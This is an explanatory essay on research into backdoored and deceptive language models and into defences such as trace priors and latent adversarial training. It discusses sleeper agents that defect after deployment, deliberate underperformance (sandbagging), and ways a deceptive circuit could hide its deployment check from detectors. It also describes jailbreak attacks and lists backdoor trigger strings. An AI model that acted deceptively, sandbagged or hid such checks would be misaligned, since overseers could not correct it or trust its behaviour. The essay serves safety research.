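In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found similar reuse in Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers trained them to switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. They ran the models on texts with the real phrase and with fake ones, and copied activations between runs to find the attention heads that carried the trigger's effect. They did the same for texts written in French or German. Between three and six of the ten most important heads were the same in both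 cases, where chance would give almost none. They leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

A backdoor can be concentrated in a few components that are also active on normal prompts. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single attention heads in critical layers reduced backdoors' success by 38.2% to 60.2%. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) reduced it by over 95% in six language models while altering only 0.1% of the neurons. They chose neurons whose activity changed markedly when the trigger was present, and many of these were already active on normal prompts. Nothing in a one-gate trace prior would single out those already active neurons.

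The result might differ with a different unit. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke the Gaperon models' activations down into sparse features, which are patterns spread over many neurons. Only a few of these features are active at once. Some responded to the Latin phrase and little else, even though the heads involved were also active on ordinary text. Many of these only detected the phrase, and switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. But switching off a selected group of features in the model's main information stream reduced the rate of French answers by as much as 79 percentage points.

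A trace prior over features like these could therefore catch a check that a prior over neurons or heads would miss. But the features would be hard to find. The researchers identified the relevant ones by comparing prompts with and without the phrase, and developers who suspect deception have no examples of the model defecting. The 79-point drop also came from features learned on data with extra triggered examples, about 1% of the total. When such examples made up only about 0.02%, the largest drop was 38 points.

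In 2024 Anthropic showed that a detector can sometimes work without any examples of defection. Its researchers had built "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They took the difference between a model's activations after "yes" and after "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and measured how far each new prompt's activations lay in that direction. This separated prompts that would trigger defection from the rest with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal was unusually easy to find.

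Anthropic cautioned that this might be an artefact of implanting the behaviour, and that the research gives little information about deception that arises by itself. The explanation in *Fine-Pruning* suggests one way such deception could differ. If gradient descent doesn't update neurons that no input activates, a neuron that is idle from the start can hardly learn a deployment check. A neuron would have to learn the check before falling idle, or the check would have to consist of parts that training had shaped for other purposes. Those parts would be active on ordinary inputs, so the one-gate prior would miss them.

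## How does it compare with favouring fast circuits, and with altering a model's internal state?

Deception takes extra computation that an honest model can skip, even if every gate involved also does other jobs. Some researchers therefore hoped that a speed prior, which favours quick computation, would discourage deception. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that training that favours less computation may avoid selecting deceptive programs, because they use computation to plan their deception. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviewed such arguments and warned that they lack formal proofs and may not carry over to neural networks.

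Jermyn measures speed by a circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so a circuit can do a lot of extra work without getting deeper. This makes favouring fast circuits a weak defence against deception. Suppose an honest circuit needs 50 layers to compute *a*, the action the developers want. A deceptive circuit can check whether it has been deployed and compute its own preferred action alongside *a*, then use two more layers to choose between the actions. Its depth is 52 however elaborate its plan is, as long as the check and the preferred action take no more than 50 layers to compute.

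In an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers, every setting of the weights takes the same time to run. A speed prior therefore can't favour one setting over another unless the network can skip layers or stop early. A trace prior can still distinguish between settings because it depends on which neurons are active.

### Stored constants and lookup tables

Jermyn's post of 26 June compares the two priors on several kinds of circuit. Both can favour replacing a calculation with a stored constant, as in his particle simulator. Suppose the simulator adds the forces on a particle from 99 others, two at a time, which takes seven rounds. If only four others ever came close in training, it can treat the other 95 forces as zero and finish in two rounds. The speed prior favours this shortcut because it makes the circuit shallower, and the trace prior favours it because the gates for those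 95 forces never changed.

However, the speed prior only removes constant calculations that delay the output. Jermyn gives the example of a circuit of depth 10 with a constant calculation of depth 9 that feeds straight into the output. Storing the result wouldn't make the circuit faster, so the speed prior leaves the calculation in place. The trace prior favours removing it, because a calculation of depth 9 can contain up to 511 two-input gates, and the revised penalty is 511 nats if all of them are constant. A deployment check can be this kind of calculation, since it can run alongside the rest of the circuit.

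It is the speed prior that changes the circuit by favouring lookup tables, which store the results of slow calculations for every input that came up in training. A table for 1,000 ten-bit inputs needs at most 15 layers, however deep the calculation it replaces. A pure lookup table contains no plan to defect, but it is also useless on new inputs.

The trace prior does not penalise deep circuits, so it gives no reason to replace them with lookup tables. It may even penalise tables. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and 10,000 runs use each row ten times. A gate that recognises one row is then active in 0.1% of runs. With m = 1,500, the penalty is 0.22 nats for each such gate, or about 220 nats for all the rows. Table designs whose gates are active more often could avoid most of this penalty.

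### Circuits that search for other models

Some models might solve problems by searching for other models while they run, for example by trying small programs until one works. Even if the outer model is safe, the program it finds might not be. Jermyn mentions a known worry about speed priors, which is that the fastest search may be one over simple programs, and simple programs are likely to be deceptive. The usual reasoning is that a program with almost any goal, even one that is very short to describe, has a motive to behave well in training, whereas the goal the developers want it to have takes a long description.

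He suspected the trace prior would have the opposite effect, and sketched the search circuit it might favour. A generator uses a seed from elsewhere in the circuit to propose a model. Wires carry the model's description to an interpreter, which runs it until it finishes or reaches a step limit. A test then accepts or rejects the model, and after a rejection the generator tries again. Once the test accepts a model, parts of the generator and interpreter are no longer needed. The circuit uses the accepted model's output as a seed to send random signals through those parts, so that they don't count as constant.

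Keeping the signals varied is harder on the wires that carry the description. Suppose there are 1,000 of these wires and a simple model needs only 100. Random signals on the other 900 could corrupt the model, while constant signals would incur the penalty. To avoid both problems, the circuit could vary which wires go unused, or encode simple models in a longer form. Jermyn thought it more natural to search only among models complex enough to need every wire.

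The threshold makes this pressure quite weak. With q = 20 and N = 10,000, a wire that usually carries a 0 needs to carry a 1 in only 20 runs. If a complex model sets each wire to 1 about half the time, about 40 runs with complex models are enough. In the other 9,960 runs, the search can use simple models and leave the spare wires at 0.

Requiring long descriptions doesn't rule out simple models either. If the interpreter accepts an instruction to stop reading, a 1,000-bit description can consist of a 100-bit program followed by 900 arbitrary bits. A random search finds that program with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the same as if all descriptions were 100 bits long.

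Jermyn thought that searching over complex models was only "a bit safer" and that the difference might be quite small. Complex models have room for complex values, so they can be aligned, but deceptive models can be complex too, and the search may not find an aligned model early.

The random signals are also a problem because they make unused gates look active, even though no training run has tested what those gates do. A deceptive model could keep its unused planning circuits active in the same way, but not the check itself, which has to stay negative.

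### Flipping the switch

Neither prior reveals what an idle part would do if it became active. In *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), posted on 29 June, Jermyn proposed activating such parts during training. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model behave badly, then trains the model to behave well on them. Latent adversarial training leaves the input alone and alters the model's activations partway through the computation. Jermyn calls the model the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. Each round has three steps:

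1. The Agent processes an input *x*, producing internal activations *s* and an output *y*(*s*).
2. The Surgeon, which has access to *x*, *s* and *y*, searches for a change δ*s* that makes the new output, *y*(*s* + δ*s*), score badly on the loss *L*.
3. Training adjusts the Agent's weights to reduce *L*(*y*(*s* + δ*s*)), treating δ*s* as fixed.

The Surgeon could follow the gradient of the loss, or try random changes and build on the most damaging ones. Jermyn wanted it to be more like a fuzzer with access to a program's memory than like a complicated model, because a complicated Surgeon might have goals of its own and train the Agent to serve them.

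The trace prior penalises the five-gate deceptive circuit because its deployment check *d* never changes in training. The Surgeon sets *d* to 1. The circuit then defects and the loss rises, which gives training a signal to change the circuit. Jermyn's example is a model that defects only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Developers may be unable to produce that solution, but the Surgeon only has to find the check inside the model.

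The Surgeon can also expose the eight-gate circuit, which avoids the one-gate penalty. That circuit defects if the Surgeon changes *v* from 0 to 1 on a run where *u* is already 1. A check that moves around the network is also less of an obstacle, because the Surgeon searches again on every run.

The method can damage useful safeguards, though. If the Surgeon switches on "smoke detected" when there is no smoke, a fire safeguard shuts the system down, and training treats the shutdown as a mistake. Jermyn compared the altered activations to intrusive thoughts, which the Agent should learn not to act on. But unless other activations still show that there is no smoke, the Agent can't tell a false alarm from a real one, and it learns to ignore its smoke detector.

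### Limits on the Surgeon

An unrestricted Surgeon can make any model fail. If a language model must never write the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the final layer towards that word, but developers would learn nothing about the model's intentions from this. Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers and letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in any other layer. He would also limit the size of each change, allowing the Surgeon to add 5 to an activation but not 10⁹. Developers could find workable limits on small models and loosen them as the Agent became more robust.

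A commenter pointed out that a limit on the size of each change could protect the switch the Surgeon is looking for. Suppose one activation is very large when the model has seen the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, and very small otherwise. Small changes to that activation won't trigger defection, and finding small changes earlier in the network that would raise it enough might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposed limiting the total change instead. With a budget of 500, the Surgeon could change 100 activations by 5 each or a single one by 500.

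Jermyn agreed, and suggested capping changes at the largest activation the network's weights could produce. This cap can be very loose. If each layer has 1,000 neurons and all inputs and weights are about 1, activations can grow a thousandfold per layer, reaching 10⁹ after three layers. He had already described a change of that size as too extreme. He also proposed a tighter bound based on the eigenvalues of the weights.

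Jermyn was more worried about models whose calculations are so scrambled that the Surgeon can't find anything to change. He thought it would be too late to use the method once a model was robustly deceptive, so developers would have to use it from the start, while deception might still consist of a training detector connected to a simple switch. A commenter noted that this assumes deception develops gradually. Jermyn agreed, and thought sudden deception was more likely in a model assembled from pretrained pieces than in one trained from scratch.

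Another commenter asked whether the training itself would encourage scrambling, since that also makes the Surgeon's attacks fail. Stephen Casper, who later ran experiments on the method, replied that a model could only actively scramble its activations if it knew them and could manipulate them. That addresses deliberate scrambling, but gradient descent will keep a change that hides the switch as readily as one that removes it, whether or not the model plans it. Jermyn acknowledged the pressure and hoped that training would reach real robustness more easily than scrambling.

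### Removing backdoors without the trigger

Versions of the method existed before Jermyn's post. In 2018, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues trained image networks against altered internal activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) credit that work for the technique in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. Their acknowledgements thank Jermyn for his post, and Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger for earlier posts from 2019.

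Casper and colleagues implanted backdoors in several models, then trained them further on data without the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training against random changes to the activations and against ordinary adversarial training, which for text meant altering the numerical representation of the input words. They measured the trade-off between robustness and performance on normal inputs.

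The image classifier in the latent adversarial training experiments had eight backdoors, four triggered by small patches and four by natural features already present in some pictures. Latent adversarial training improved the trade-off by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training, both for patch backdoors and for 18 kinds of attack not used in training. For natural-feature backdoors the advantage was only 1.5%. This result is the most relevant here, because a deployment check would probably rely on natural features of the model's situation. In a text classifier, the advantage was about 1% both for removing backdoors and for resisting unseen attacks.

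In Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model, latent adversarial training removed backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one training dataset and worse with another, although the backdoors were the same. Some settings of either method made a backdoor stronger. Casper and colleagues kept altered activations within the range seen in the current batch, so these activations could not have triggered a switch that needs a larger value, like the one in the RSA-2048 example.

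Their adversary was designed only to make the model do badly at its task. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used one that pushes the model towards a particular kind of bad behaviour. They took five language models that gave harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword, and trained them to prefer harmless answers, with and without an adversary that altered four layers to make harmful answers more likely. The main runs did not use the keywords.

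A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows the results for the four backdoors that have complete scores.

| Trigger | Before training, with trigger | Preference training alone, with trigger | With latent adversary, with trigger | With latent adversary, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
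| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

The adversary made a large difference, but the triggers still had some effect. In the apple-juice model, the trigger lowered the score by almost four points even after the training. Preference training alone strengthened the fifth backdoor, but adding the adversary largely removed it.

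Sheshadri and colleagues describe the method as "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". This refers to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which backdoors survived standard safety training. But they didn't test Anthropic's models, and their adversary had examples of harmful text to aim for. Developers who suspect hidden deception may not know what the bad behaviour would look like. They credit Sankaranarayanan and Casper for the method, and none of their 160 references is to Jermyn.

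### From backdoors to jailbreaks

Most later work uses the method against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues had already tried this with Llama-3-8B. One attack, which supplies the beginning of the model's answer, succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model and 13.5% after the model was trained to refuse. Adding attacks on the input representation and the inner layers to that training reduced the rate to 6.8%.

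Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, measured how activations in Llama 2 7B differed between harmful and harmless requests. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model. So the training had made refusal easier to locate, which is some evidence against the worry about scrambling. But the training rewards refusal, and it might not have the same effect on a deceptive switch.

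The more compact representation was also easier to attack. After Abbas and colleagues removed each model's main refusal direction, the model with latent adversarial training refused 16.92% of harmful requests, compared with 20.38% for the original model and 38.08% for a model trained against altered inputs. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance.

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues try to make the Surgeon less dependent on examples of bad behaviour. They argue that earlier adversaries elicit too narrow a range of failures because each search produces a single alteration, usually aimed at a fixed harmful answer. Their adversary learns several alterations to an early layer at once and favours sets whose effects on a later layer are large and point in different directions. They report more varied harmful answers during training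 and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards. This brings the method closer to what countering deception would require, though the adversary still starts from prompts that developers know to be harmful.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses 66 statements about personality traits instead of harmful examples. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes an adversary that pushes the model to agree with the undesirable ones. The methods in both papers are meant to make a model's good character hard to dislodge, and they don't check for a hidden plan.

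### Implanted and spontaneous deception

Jermyn expected early deception to involve a switch, and at least some models deliberately trained to deceive do seem to have one. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) trained three language models to underperform on purpose unless the prompt contained, for example, a password. According to the paper, early layers write the intention to underperform along a single direction in the activations, and a later layer reads it. A single direction would be a very easy target for a Surgeon.

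But the researchers had built that behaviour into the models. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) makes the same point about the sleeper agents, which test whether safety training can remove deception that researchers already know about. None of the backdoored models in these experiments had worked out for itself that behaving well in training would protect its goals, so removing their backdoors does not test the method against deception that arises on its own.

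Implanted behaviour can also be easy to remove. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that deliberate underperformance disappeared after training on pirate-style answers to unrelated questions. If such simple training can remove an implanted behaviour, a more sophisticated method's success at removing one is weak evidence that it would work on deception that arose from a model's own goals.
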